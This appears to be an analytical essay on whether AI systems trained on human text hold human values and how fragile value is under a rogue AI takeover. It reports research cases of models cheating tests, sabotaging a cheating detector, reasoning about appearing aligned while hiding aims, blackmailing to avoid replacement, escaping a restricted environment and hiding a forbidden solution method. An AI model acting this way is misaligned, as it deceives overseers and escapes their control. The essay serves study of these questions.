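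Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, informally divide human values into the values people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. They suggest giving an AI a core of mammalian motives, such as attachment and playfulness, and then letting it refine its understanding of human values by studying the whole digitised record of human culture. Developers of language models have in effect taken only the second step, training their systems on an enormous amount of text, including text about love and grief, without first giving them mammalian motives.

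### What predicting human text teaches

In 2009 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that encounters people as unfamiliar objects in its environment. A language model instead starts by learning to predict what people write. Suppose a story says that a nurse has discovered her friend stealing morphine from the ward. To assign sensible probabilities to what the nurse does next, the model needs some grasp of loyalty, duty to patients and the fear of losing a job, and of how people usually weigh these against one another.

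Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) makes the most careful recent case that we should expect partial alignment by default from AIs trained on human text and feedback. Human language is full of evaluation. People bind themselves when they promise, and when they make an excuse they accept a standard while asking for an exception to it. A network that learns to predict such language picks up what the essay calls a normative prior, a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer and how help and harm are related. Later training selects among patterns of behaviour the network already contains, which is easier than creating values from nothing. The essay accepts the orthogonality thesis in the abstract but calls it misleading for systems made this way.

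The old worry that an AI would misunderstand what people want looks much weaker as a result. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) points out that ten years ago nobody could convey to a computer what people's words meant or what they preferred, and that people now can. An AI is now less likely to design a deadly virus because it misunderstood an instruction to fix the climate. But the AI in the spam-filter story already understood why people would object to being killed, and this had no effect on what it did.

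Knowing a value is different from holding it. A detective can know exactly what a burglar wants without wanting it himself. An agent holds a value to the extent that it acts on that value for the value's own sake, including in unfamiliar situations, when nobody is watching, and when it could gain something else by acting differently. Training an AI only to predict human text rewards it for knowing what people value, whether or not it holds those values itself.

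The Cosmos Institute essay considers this objection, comparing the network to an actor who can play a saint or a villain equally well without being a saint. It replies that a network trained on the full range of human judgement contains the structure that makes later training work. That is a reason to think developers can find good values in the network to strengthen, but they might still strengthen something else.

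The essay's main experimental evidence has the same limit. In March 2026 a research group compared networks before and after post-training on thousands of human decisions in strategic games. The versions without post-training predicted human behaviour better by a ratio of nearly ten to one in games with several rounds, where people reciprocate and retaliate, though the post-trained versions did better in single-round games. The result shows that pretraining teaches a network a lot about how people deal with each other, but not that the network shares their values, since a skilled con man can also predict people well.

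The essay also states what would count against its view. It would count against the view if networks fresh from pretraining showed no more tendency towards human behaviour under one framing of a prompt than under another, or if developers could align an agent just as easily without any human language, demonstrations or feedback in its training.

### What feedback reinforces

Human raters and automatic tests assess only a system's outputs, so fine-tuning may strengthen either the value the developers intended or some other tendency that led to the same answers.

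Suppose developers want an honest assistant and collect 1,000 comparisons between a true answer and a false one. The rater correctly chooses the true answer in 950 of them, but mistakenly prefers a confident falsehood in the other 50. A network that always gives the true answer matches the rater's choice 950 times, while a network that gives whatever the rater will believe matches it all 1,000 times. The feedback therefore slightly favours the second network, and the two give the same answers in the 950 cases the rater judged correctly. Training might still produce the honest network if honesty is easier to learn, but human writing contains plenty about flattery as well as a great deal about honesty.

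In the discussion below Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), two commenters disagreed about whether something like this had happened. One said he had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document that it could not read properly. It invented quotations that were just what he wanted, and when he insisted on real ones, it invented more. He thought the system had learned to produce whatever would earn a high reward if it were genuine. The other replied that this was ordinary hallucination, since any made-up result will resemble what was asked for. The case doesn't show which of them is right, but either way, a rater who did not check the document would have rewarded the invented quotations.

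In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment, both of which developers want from training. A goal-aligned system tries to accomplish the goal that people set for it. Value alignment is the ability to hold high-level principles and extend them sensibly to conflicting instructions or strange situations. Pachocki thinks that value alignment matters more in the long run, and that nobody can assume it by default, because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence.

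Pachocki describes two ways developers now try to give an AI human values, and finds a weakness in each. One is to reward a system during reinforcement learning for behaving as a written specification requires. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. His example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents kept to a limit on manipulating people but disregarded the spirit of other values that OpenAI had taught them in other settings. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

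The other method relies on pretraining. Developers add texts that encourage good conduct, or steer the network towards the well-behaved characters it learned from human writing. According to Pachocki, the result may not last through enough further training on very hard objectives. A system whose reasoning generally sounds principled can learn motivated reasoning, reinterpreting its principles until they permit whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. If so, a system could keep describing its values in the same terms while they influenced its actions less and less. Pachocki also reports progress, and considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

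### The case that alignment is already happening

Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher, thinks the evidence now contradicts the older arguments' prediction that heavier optimisation would make AIs value things that humans don't. Developers have since applied more and more reinforcement learning, and in his experience the systems have become better at following their developers' intentions. He proposes that models learn what is good and bad during pretraining, and that later training quickly pushes them towards what is good.

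One of his examples is an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. A language model played a stock trader under pressure to perform, received an illegal tip about a merger, bought the shares and covered it up. Garriga-Alonso reads this as a subordinate doing what the boss seemed to want. The rate of misconduct fell to almost 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to almost 100% when they strongly encouraged it. He also cites Cundy and Gleave (2025), who cut a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5% by training it against a lie detector that reads its internal activity.

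The trading experiment supports him less than he thinks. The model did as it was told, which is goal alignment in Pachocki's sense. An honest trader would not need a warning against insider trading, and would refuse if the firm encouraged it. A model whose conduct varies between 0% and 100% depending on its instructions has not shown any attachment of its own to honesty. This obedience is still good news for someone worried about an AI that disobeys everyone, but it is weak evidence of what the AI would do once nobody could instruct it.

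Garriga-Alonso and Tomasik can both be right, because they mean different things by "default". Garriga-Alonso includes the work of large teams that try hard to align their systems, and he wants that work to continue. Tomasik excludes any such effort that succeeds, so if Garriga-Alonso is right, that changes only the chance of success. The Cosmos Institute essay comes closer to contradicting Tomasik, since it credits part of the good behaviour to pretraining, which developers do mainly to make systems capable.

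Some people who work on alignment share part of this optimism. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal document at Anthropic, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. Its author finds it a pretty close choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want, but does not think this settles what will happen with more capable systems.

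### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Asking whether a model's values are human makes sense only if it has values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' choices are consistent enough to fit a utility function. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that they used 500 outcomes described in text and asked each of 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time. In a typical prompt for such questions, according to *Incoherent Values?* (2026), the model reads two observations about the world and is asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, Mazeika and colleagues sampled the most informative ones.

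They then fitted what statisticians call a Thurstonian model. It assumes that each outcome has an average utility μ, and that the utility varies randomly around this average with variance σ² each time the question comes up. The probability that the system chooses A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If A averages 1, B averages 0 and each has a variance of ½, the formula gives Φ(1), so the system should choose A about 84% of the time. Not every set of choices fits such a model. If a system usually prefers peace to wealth, wealth to knowledge and knowledge to peace, no set of averages will reproduce its choices.

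The models' choices fitted well, and the fit improved as models became more capable. It also held across translation into seven languages, changes of phrasing and the addition of unrelated text. Some of the preferences were disturbing. The paper's abstract mentions cases in which AIs valued themselves over humans. The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the research, presents the results in its newsletter *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval* as a challenge to the view that a model's outputs merely reflect biases in its training data.

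That last inference is weak because a model could learn a consistent ranking from its training data, since people fairly consistently favor peace over war and health over sickness in their writing. More capable models would reproduce that ranking more faithfully, so their consistency would increase whether or not they cared about the things being ranked.

Later researchers have confirmed the consistency but questioned its importance. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects (religions, animals, countries and policies). The fitted rankings predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and 88.9% for the worst of the 28 combinations of model and subject. But when the researchers used the rankings in experiments on behaviour, the outcomes that models preferred in the questionnaire failed to work as incentives.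 We would doubt a person's claim to care deeply about a charity if they made no extra effort when it stood to benefit.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* argues that a model's preferences also change with the setting in which people deploy it. This is compatible with the stability that Mazeika and colleagues found, because they varied the form of the question, and changing its capitalization or language is a smaller change than a new deployment setting. But *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found inconsistencies in models' moral preferences just by sampling several phrasings, where most tests use one. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Rozen and colleagues, who found that apparent consistency depends strongly on how researchers elicit the values, and Gu and colleagues, who found that the preferences models state diverge substantially from the ones their choices reveal.

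Given these results, a model's answer to a forced choice on the questionnaires, whether alarming or reassuring, is weak evidence of how it would act if it had the power. The results also count against imagining present models as agents with one fixed utility function, as Tomasik suspected of rogue AIs in general.

### When narrow training changes a whole character

Researchers have learned more by changing a model's training and observing what else changes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. Nothing in the data concerned ethics or politics. They then asked the model open-ended questions about other matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about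 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

A control experiment suggests why. The researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned. The code was identical, so the first copy's misalignment must have come from what the code implied about its writer. A plausible explanation is that the network has learned many characters from human writing, and training it to slip flaws into a trusting user's code makes it more likely to act like the characters who would do that, who tend to be malicious in other ways too.

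In that study the researchers chose the bad examples themselves. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) looked at what happens when a model discovers bad behaviour in training. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew could be cheated in these ways. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and at the same point in training it became worse on every measure of misalignment they used, although they had not trained it to do any of those things. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, in about half of cases it reasoned about how to appear aligned while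 hiding other aims.

The researchers tried two ways to reduce the model's misalignment. Ordinary training on human feedback made it behave well in conversations that resembled that training, but it remained misaligned in more autonomous tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. The reward was the same whether or not the model was told this, so what it learned about values depended on what the cheating meant in context. Garriga-Alonso takes this as good news, because it suggests that models connect cheating with being bad and that developers can break the connection. The finding also means that developers can unintentionally give a model bad values by rewarding cheating they failed to notice.

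These experiments fit the Cosmos Institute's account fairly well. Its essay describes another Anthropic study, which found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and traced them largely to pretraining. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model blackmailed more often in a test. The essay concludes that models inherit "all of us", including what desperate people do. This supports the idea that a language model's conduct is human in origin, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the model has the values people would want it to have.

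### How well aligned are the newest systems?

Developers report large improvements. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that he was nervous in early 2025, when he was seeing models that lied, hacked tests and readily blackmailed people to avoid replacement. His team's best measure uses three AI systems. One tries to get the second to misbehave, for example by asking it to help run a shop on the dark web, and the third judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Leike rates OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about level with Opus 4.5. After some fairly simple additions to the training data, the kind of misconduct that included blackmail fell to essentially zero.

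These are a developer's figures for its own products, and Leike calls the measure very imperfect. His team also uses it to decide what to fix, so it is a less independent test of whether the fixes changed the underlying values. Models also sometimes recognise a test and may behave better because of it. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made the model much more likely to notice tests. The final version noticed them less and also misbehaved less, so Leike thinks test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement.

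A commenter on Garriga-Alonso's post points to less favorable results for the same model in the system card for Opus 4.5, the report Anthropic published alongside it. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the model cheated 35% of the time even though the prompt asked it to report the problem instead. Anthropic described a later model, Claude Mythos, in April 2026, and the Cosmos Institute essay calls it the company's most aligned model at that point. According to its system card, Mythos broke out of a restricted environment and posted details of its method on obscure public websites. The card also describes rare cases in which Mythos found an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection.

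The Cosmos Institute essay describes these as the faults of an overworked professional and finds no sign of a coherent alien goal. The description is reasonable, but it is less reassuring than the essay intends, because an employer would hesitate to put someone who hides how he got an answer in charge of everything. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, but their alignment has not improved enough to match the higher stakes that come with greater capability.

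### From supervised models to one that could take over

No AI system has yet been in a position to take over the world, so the evidence about how AIs behave comes from models that people can retrain or switch off. Under those conditions, a model that holds human values will behave well, but so will one that has learned that good behaviour earns reward. The two would behave differently once good behaviour stopped earning reward. Pachocki therefore wants future AIs to keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them.

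More testing of the same kind provides only limited assurance. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 scenarios and finds no serious misconduct. The auditor can be 95% confident that the misconduct rate in similar scenarios is below about one in 1,000, but that still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million uses. This estimate applies only to scenarios like those tested. A real opportunity to seize control would be unlike all of them, and a clever system might be able to tell the difference.

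Garriga-Alonso answers that developers can read the reasoning that models write out before they act, and have never found one scheming to take over the world. This is real evidence about the models he was discussing. But Pachocki, whose company has relied heavily on this method, reports that it is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything out and are better at manipulating their own reasoning. Leike thinks researchers are working "on easy mode" while they can still understand what their models produce. He hopes to use trustworthy models about as capable as humans to work out how to align more capable ones.

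Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on how quickly AI systems gain power. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can learn from many failures. He doesn't think a single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If he is right, developers will see partial failures before a complete one. But this is a reason to think a takeover is unlikely, while Tomasik's claim is about what a rogue AI would do if it did take over.

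This difference matters more than the literature on alignment by default acknowledges. An AI with human values would rarely seize the world against its builders' wishes, so the AIs that do so will not be a representative sample of all AIs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of 1,000 AIs powerful enough to take over, 900 have roughly human values and 100 do not. If 1% of the first group and half of the second would take over, there would be nine rogue AIs with human values and 50 without. About 85% of the rogue AIs would then lack human values, even though 90% of all the AIs have them. Evidence that training usually works is therefore a good reason to expect fewer rogue AIs, but a much weaker reason to expect a rogue AI to share our values.

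The experiments do suggest that a rogue AI descended from today's language models might be less alien than a paperclip maximiser. When Betley and colleagues' model went wrong, it talked about enslaving people, an ambition many humans have had. An AI that adopted the character of a tyrant might want obedience or glory. Its values would be human in that sense, but it would advance the preferences of hardly anyone living under it.

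## If an AI's values were close to human values, how much would be lost?

A rogue AI descended from a language model might share many human values. Yudkowsky thinks an AI with most of our values could still produce almost none of what we care about. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that the future will be nearly worthless unless whatever steers it has inherited human morality reliably and in detail.

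Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom, the desire not to do the same thing again and again. He imagines that a mind with almost every human value except this one would find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time, in every part of space it could reach. In another example, a mind seeks the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third mind cares about everything except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky is not sure that this last mind is possible. He claims that any one of several omissions like these would destroy nearly all value, though he accepts that many others would not.

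An intelligent agent has to try new things to find better options, but Yudkowsky argues that it doesn't need boredom to do so, because it can explore purely as a means to an end. Suppose a man who cares only about food spends a year in a strange town. He might try ten restaurants and then eat at the best one for the remaining 355 nights. An AI that had searched long enough would stop searching for the same reason. People go on wanting novelty after it has stopped being useful, which Yudkowsky thinks is an accident of how we evolved.

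Which values the AI shares with us matters more than how many. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky ranks sympathy, boredom and consciousness first among the things whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value. He adds that if an alien species had independently evolved just these three, we might want to be friends with it.

### Slight differences and strong optimisation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith states the idea more precisely. Take two agents, A and B, whose values on reflection differ slightly. Value fragility is the claim that if A optimises the future very intensely for its own values on reflection, we should expect the result to be quite low in value by B's. This applies in both directions, so a paperclip maximiser would see as little value in a flourishing human civilisation as people see in paperclips. It may also apply between two humans.

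Carlsmith distinguishes fragility, the claim that small differences in values lead to disastrous outcomes, from the claim that agents with slightly different psychologies will endorse different values after reflection. Either claim could be true without the other. Perhaps a wide range of starting points leads to the same values on reflection, in which case a slightly mistrained AI would come to want what people want, even if fragility is true. Or perhaps reflection leaves agents with somewhat different values, but these lead to similar futures. If the AI reflects before it acts, a small error in training is ruinous only if both claims are true. If it acts first, fragility is enough, because reflecting later would not undo what it had done.

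Fragility is most plausible when optimisation is strong, roughly meaning that the agent searches a very wide range of options and goes to great lengths to get the one it ranks highest. Suppose people value two things, *x* and *y*, and an AI values only *x*. At first it can choose between three modest projects. One yields 20 units of *x* and 20 of *y*, another 30 and 28, and the last 40 and 35. The AI and people both prefer the last project, so anyone who tested the AI on these choices would think it had human values. Then the AI gains control of 100 units of resources, each of which it can turn into one unit of *x* or one of *y*. Making any *y* would now leave it with less *x*, so it makes only *x*.

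The two rankings agreed at first because the better projects happened to produce more of both goods. Once the AI could choose any split, *x* and *y* no longer had to rise together. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its intended target once someone optimises for it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, describe a less artificial case. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's wellbeing consists only of good experiences, also includes things like knowledge and friendship, or consists of getting what one wants. Under all three theories, much the same things are good for people today, such as better health and more money. But a civilisation that could design new beings might create some that felt constant bliss but had no knowledge or friends, and others that had every preference satisfied but few good experiences. The theories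 would differ on how well those beings' lives went, so an AI with the wrong theory could seem benevolent until it was able to create them.

### Splitting a hundred units

How much human value survives depends on what kind of mistake the AI makes. Suppose human value is √(*xy*), where *x* and *y* are the amounts of two goods, and there are still 100 units to divide between them. The best split is 50/50, which scores 50. Because the formula multiplies the amounts, a world with none of one good is worth nothing, however much it has of the other.

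| What the AI maximises | Units of *x* and *y* it chooses | Human value |
|---|---|---|
| √(*xy*), the same as people | 50 and 50 | 50 |
| *x*^0.6 × *y*^0.4 | 60 and 40 | about 49 |
| *x*^0.9 × *y*^0.1 | 90 and 10 | 30 |
| *x* alone | 100 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* | 100 and 0 | 0 |

An AI that leaves out *y* loses everything, but one that weights the goods 0.6 and 0.4 instead of equally loses only about 2%. In general, an AI that maximises *x*^*a* × *y*^(1−*a*) spends a share *a* of its resources on *x*, and the result is worth 100√(*a*(1−*a*)) to people. This curve is nearly flat around the best split, so small errors in the weights lose very little value. Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 would lose about 0.5%.

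The last row makes this less reassuring. That AI values both goods, with the same weights as the AI that scored 49, but it adds them where people multiply them. For it, enough *x* can make up for having no *y*. Since a unit of *x* is always worth more to it than a unit of *y*, it never makes any *y*. An AI could care about everything people care about and still produce a worthless world if it had not learned that people need some of each.

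The example also assumes that human value works by multiplication. If it were √*x* + √*y*, the AI that wanted only *x* would score 10 out of a possible 14.1 or so, and people would keep roughly 70% of the value. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because the missing element seems to spoil everything else. A blissful experience loses much of its appeal if it is all there will ever be, and discoveries seem pointless if nobody is conscious of them. A future without humour, say, is less obviously worthless.

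*On the fragility of values*, a post on LessWrong, considers an AI that values everything humans value, plus something extra. Let *U* be the human utility function and *W* some other function with values between 0 and 1. An AI that maximises *U* + *W* would never give up more than one unit of *U*, because it could gain at most one unit of *W* in return. If one unit is a small amount by human standards, the world it runs will be good. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once they are fully specified, and that the danger is leaving something out when defining them.

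A commenter replies that a value left out of the AI's goals may still be well served as a side effect, since people produce a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to. In the example, the AI that wanted only *x* might need one unit of *y* for every nine units of *x*. It would then choose 90/10, and people would get 30 instead of nothing. But it would make only as much *y* as it needed, and would stop if it found a more efficient way to make *x* without *y*, just as people hope to stop producing carbon dioxide.

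### Would the AI want everything?

All the AIs in the table use every unit they have, but Carlsmith doubts that advanced agents must behave like this. He points out that a real AI might lack several features of the paperclip maximiser, which always wants more resources, cares equally about all times and places, and has only one goal, which is about outcomes. A real AI might also have commitments such as never lying. Researchers have also looked for ways to build powerful systems that optimise less hard, an approach sometimes called "soft optimisation". Carlsmith does not think the standard arguments for why rational agents must have consistent preferences justify high confidence that all sophisticated agents will become maximisers.

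Suppose an AI wants only one unit of resources, to use for something that people find worthless. That leaves 99 units, which are worth up to 49.5 if people split them evenly. This AI might share no human values, but people lose only 1% of what they could have had, whereas they lost everything when the AI wanted *x*, which they also value.

However, the AI would have to be satisfied with *probably* getting its one unit. The spam filter discussed earlier had a modest goal, but it killed everyone who might have interfered. An AI that wanted to be as certain as possible of keeping its unit could use the other 99 to defend it.

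It also matters whether the AI is completely or only nearly satisfied. Carlsmith considers an AI that gets 99% of the utility available to it from very few resources and needs whole galaxies for the last 1%. After a takeover, nobody could stop it from taking the galaxies, and it would have a reason to take them unless it also cared about leaving them alone.

An AI whose values were close to human values would have much less reason to attempt a takeover. If it could get 99% of what it wants under human control, and would get nothing if a takeover failed, it would need a better than 99% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. An AI that could get only 10% under human control would need a better than 10% chance. The AIs that do take over will therefore tend to be those whose wants are hard to satisfy, unless a takeover is so easy that even a tiny gain justifies it.

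### Slightly wrong helpfulness

Carlsmith also worries that constant talk of paperclips makes value fragility look more plausible than it is. Paperclips are so far from human values that even an AI that optimised only weakly for them would produce little that people care about. Developers today are trying to build AIs that are helpful, honest and harmless. If an AI's ideas of these things were slightly wrong, he thinks it is much less clear how hard the AI would have to optimise before its behaviour became radically different from what people wanted.

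Suppose an AI thinks it has helped someone whenever she says she is satisfied. If she asks it to do her tax return, it does the job properly, because she would complain about mistakes. If it controlled the world, it could get many more reports of satisfaction by drugging people, or by building billions of simple machines that say "thank you". But an AI with even a roughly correct idea of harm would object to drugging people. Its other values could limit the damage from its mistake about helpfulness, so a disaster would require several of its ideas to be wrong in the same situation. However, an AI that searches a huge range of options for the highest score is likely to find such situations if they exist.

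These limits are less reassuring about a rogue AI, because its idea of harmlessness either allowed for seizing the world or wasn't enough to prevent it. Most people would consider that more than a slight misunderstanding of harmlessness.

### Several AIs instead of one

Carlsmith has not found a strong argument for the common intuition that a future shaped by several AIs with different values would be safer than one shaped by a single AI. If no AI shares a person's exact values, it is not clear why that person should like what the AIs produce together. If one AI would fill the universe with paperclips, several might fill it with paperclips, staples and drawing pins. The AIs might also bargain until they acted like a single agent with a combined set of goals. Yudkowsky thinks any sufficiently intelligent group probably could do this, but Carlsmith says whether real AIs would is a separate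 empirical question.

Suppose ten AIs divide the 100 units equally. If all ten want only *x*, the result is still 100/0 and people get nothing. If five want only *x* and five want only *y*, the result is 50/50, which gets the maximum score of 50 even though no AI has human values. So having several AIs can help if they have kept different parts of what people value.

But this works only if the two goods don't need to occur together. Suppose *x* is happiness and *y* is understanding. Half of the universe might contain blissful creatures that know nothing, and the other half unconscious machines that do brilliant science. Most people want happiness and understanding in the same lives, and by that standard neither half is worth much.

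If one of the ten AIs had exactly human values, it would split its ten units evenly and score 5, a tenth of the best result. That is far better than nothing, but Carlsmith points out that having several AIs does not make an exact match likely.

### Is the best future a narrow target?

*No Easy Eutopia*, written by Moorhouse and MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the future could lose most of its potential value even without a rogue AI. It scores futures on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It defines the scores in between by gambles, so a future scores 0.5 if getting it for certain is as good as a coin toss between extinction and the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill call any future that scores above 0.5 "mostly great", and argue that very few futures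 would be mostly great unless people made a serious effort to bring about the best outcomes.

Part of their argument is that value may be the product of many factors, as in the square-root example. These might include how many beings exist, what their wellbeing consists of and how society treats digital minds. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is ½, but the average product is about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of possible futures scores only about 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them scores about 0.48. A civilisation could be rich, free and happy and still lose most of its potential value because it got one important factor wrong.

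Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider how value increases with resources. If it increases in proportion, a wonderful society confined to the Milky Way achieves only one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. To come close to what is possible, a civilisation that reached all of them would also have to use them in nearly the best way, since Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than most others.

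One might instead think that value has an upper limit, so that a good enough society gets most of the way there with modest resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most views of this kind are demanding too:

- If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's share is so small that its contribution still increases almost in proportion to its resources.
- If the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, and good and bad things count separately, a tiny amount of suffering can be decisive. Suppose one happy star system is enough to get halfway to the upper limit. Then, if good and bad count symmetrically, one miserable star system gets halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation could fail to be mostly great because one part in 10²² of it was bad.
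- If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, many futures count as mostly great. But if a million galaxies of happiness exactly cancel a million galaxies of misery, adding one happy star system turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of the paper, suggests a view that avoids this last problem. The view multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that levels off, so one extra star system makes almost no difference among millions of galaxies. MacAskill accepts that this solves the problem but thinks the view has other problems, including that it would probably imply that humanity's early extinction would be good in expectation, because the worst futures would be so much worse than the best ones are good. The commenter agrees that these are important weaknesses.

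Another commenter objects that if the value of the future depends on a very large number of factors, people will get many of them wrong whatever they do. A tenfold improvement might only raise the future from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of its potential. MacAskill replies that this is true with 100 factors but may not be with five. The same reasoning applies to an AI takeover, because the loss is the difference between what the AI would produce and what people would have produced without it. If value is extremely fragile, people might have achieved almost none of the potential anyway, so little would be lost by this measure. If value is robust, an AI with nearly human values would do little harm. The loss from such an AI is greatest when its small mistakes are disastrous but people would have avoided them.

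People might well avoid such losses. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim at designs that fly. Humanity could likewise reach a narrow target by working out what is best and aiming for it. But an AI that had lost one important value might aim just as carefully at the wrong target.

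Even so, a future that falls far short of the best could still be very good. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), Moorhouse notes that a future with only 10⁻⁵ of the best feasible value could have far more joy and freedom than people have enjoyed so far. He and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily, with hardly any suffering and no war. Their intuitions strongly favour the certainty of this utopia over a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction, though they think these intuitions are wrong about what would be *best*. But Tomasik's claim is about what people *want*, and people's choices between gambles are good evidence about that. Anyone who would also choose the utopia over a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction values the utopia at more than 0.6 of the best.

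If most people have preferences like these, they can get most of what they want from a single star system. If a rogue AI divided 10²² star systems as in the multiplication example and gave people a weight of one in a million, it would still use 10¹⁶ of them for people, far more than a common-sense utopia needs. An AI that gave people no weight would have no reason to leave them any.

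## Could a future run by a rogue AI be good by a standard wider than the human one?

A rogue AI that left nothing for people might still fill the universe with something worthwhile. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) reports that researchers tend to think an AI takeover would be an ethical catastrophe, especially if it killed everyone or left people unable to lead flourishing lives. But Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life, even if AIs killed us all.

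Someone who finds human preferences too narrow a standard could judge by cosmopolitan values, which welcome the flourishing of minds very unlike one's own. Another option is total utilitarianism, which favours the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, no matter whose it is. A total utilitarian might think a universe containing only endless copies of one blissful creature was ideal, but a cosmopolitan who hoped for variety would be disappointed. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith remarks that the paperclip maximiser looks a lot like a total utilitarian, since its only aim is to cover the universe with one highly optimised pattern.

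### Minds that make no room for others

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to destroy everything we value, but they say they also care about non-human minds. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an entry in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they include minds that run on transistors and want nothing that people want. They would find a civilisation locked into 21st-century human values dystopian. Soares took the same position in 2023, writing that he would count it as a win if strange minds filled the future and had fun in ways he could hardly understand.

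Yudkowsky and Soares object to a rogue AI because it probably would not care about other minds in return. They argue that most possible minds do not care whether others flourish. If such a mind also wants as many resources as it can get, it will take what others need, including what civilisations that have not arisen yet would need. Once it controls a region of the universe, no one there can pursue any goals but its own. They call this a cosmic paradox of tolerance, because a person who wants a diverse future has to refuse control to some of the minds she would happily include in it. They can imagine a mature civilisation deliberately creating a few minds that do not care about variety, with suitable safeguards, but they would not give such a mind absolute power over its neighbours.

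Soares illustrates the point with a story about humans who meet the drones of an ant queen. The queen is conscious. She would like to kill the humans and use their resources, but they are too strong, so she offers to trade. The humans are surprised, because they expected conscious beings to naturally respect one another, but the drones tell them this is a peculiarity of humans. The humans can still wish the queen well, but their goodwill gives her no reason to feel the same about them.

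The weakest step in this argument is the claim about most possible minds. Like the orthogonality thesis, it is weak evidence about the minds developers will build. A language model learns from text that includes many pleas for tolerance, and an AI with modest wants might leave others nearly everything. Still, an AI that has taken control from everyone else is unlikely to want to leave others room.

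### Complex goals and empty worlds

Soares wrote a parable, which Yudkowsky and Soares reprint, to argue that an AI with more complicated goals than a paperclip maximiser would not necessarily create a more valuable world. People who find the paperclip maximiser too simple sometimes infer that it would. In the parable, an AI engineer doubts that the system he is training will be obsessed with one thing. A colleague replies that people would look obsessed to a machine that wanted titanium cubes, since they would fill galaxies with happy people and never spare one galaxy for cubes. The engineer then says that the AI's values will at least be complex, and that he values complexity. At that moment the AI becomes superintelligent, burns everyone for fuel, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. No two puppets say the same thing, but nobody is watching. The AI never had feelings, and it has long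 since had itself taken apart to make more shows.

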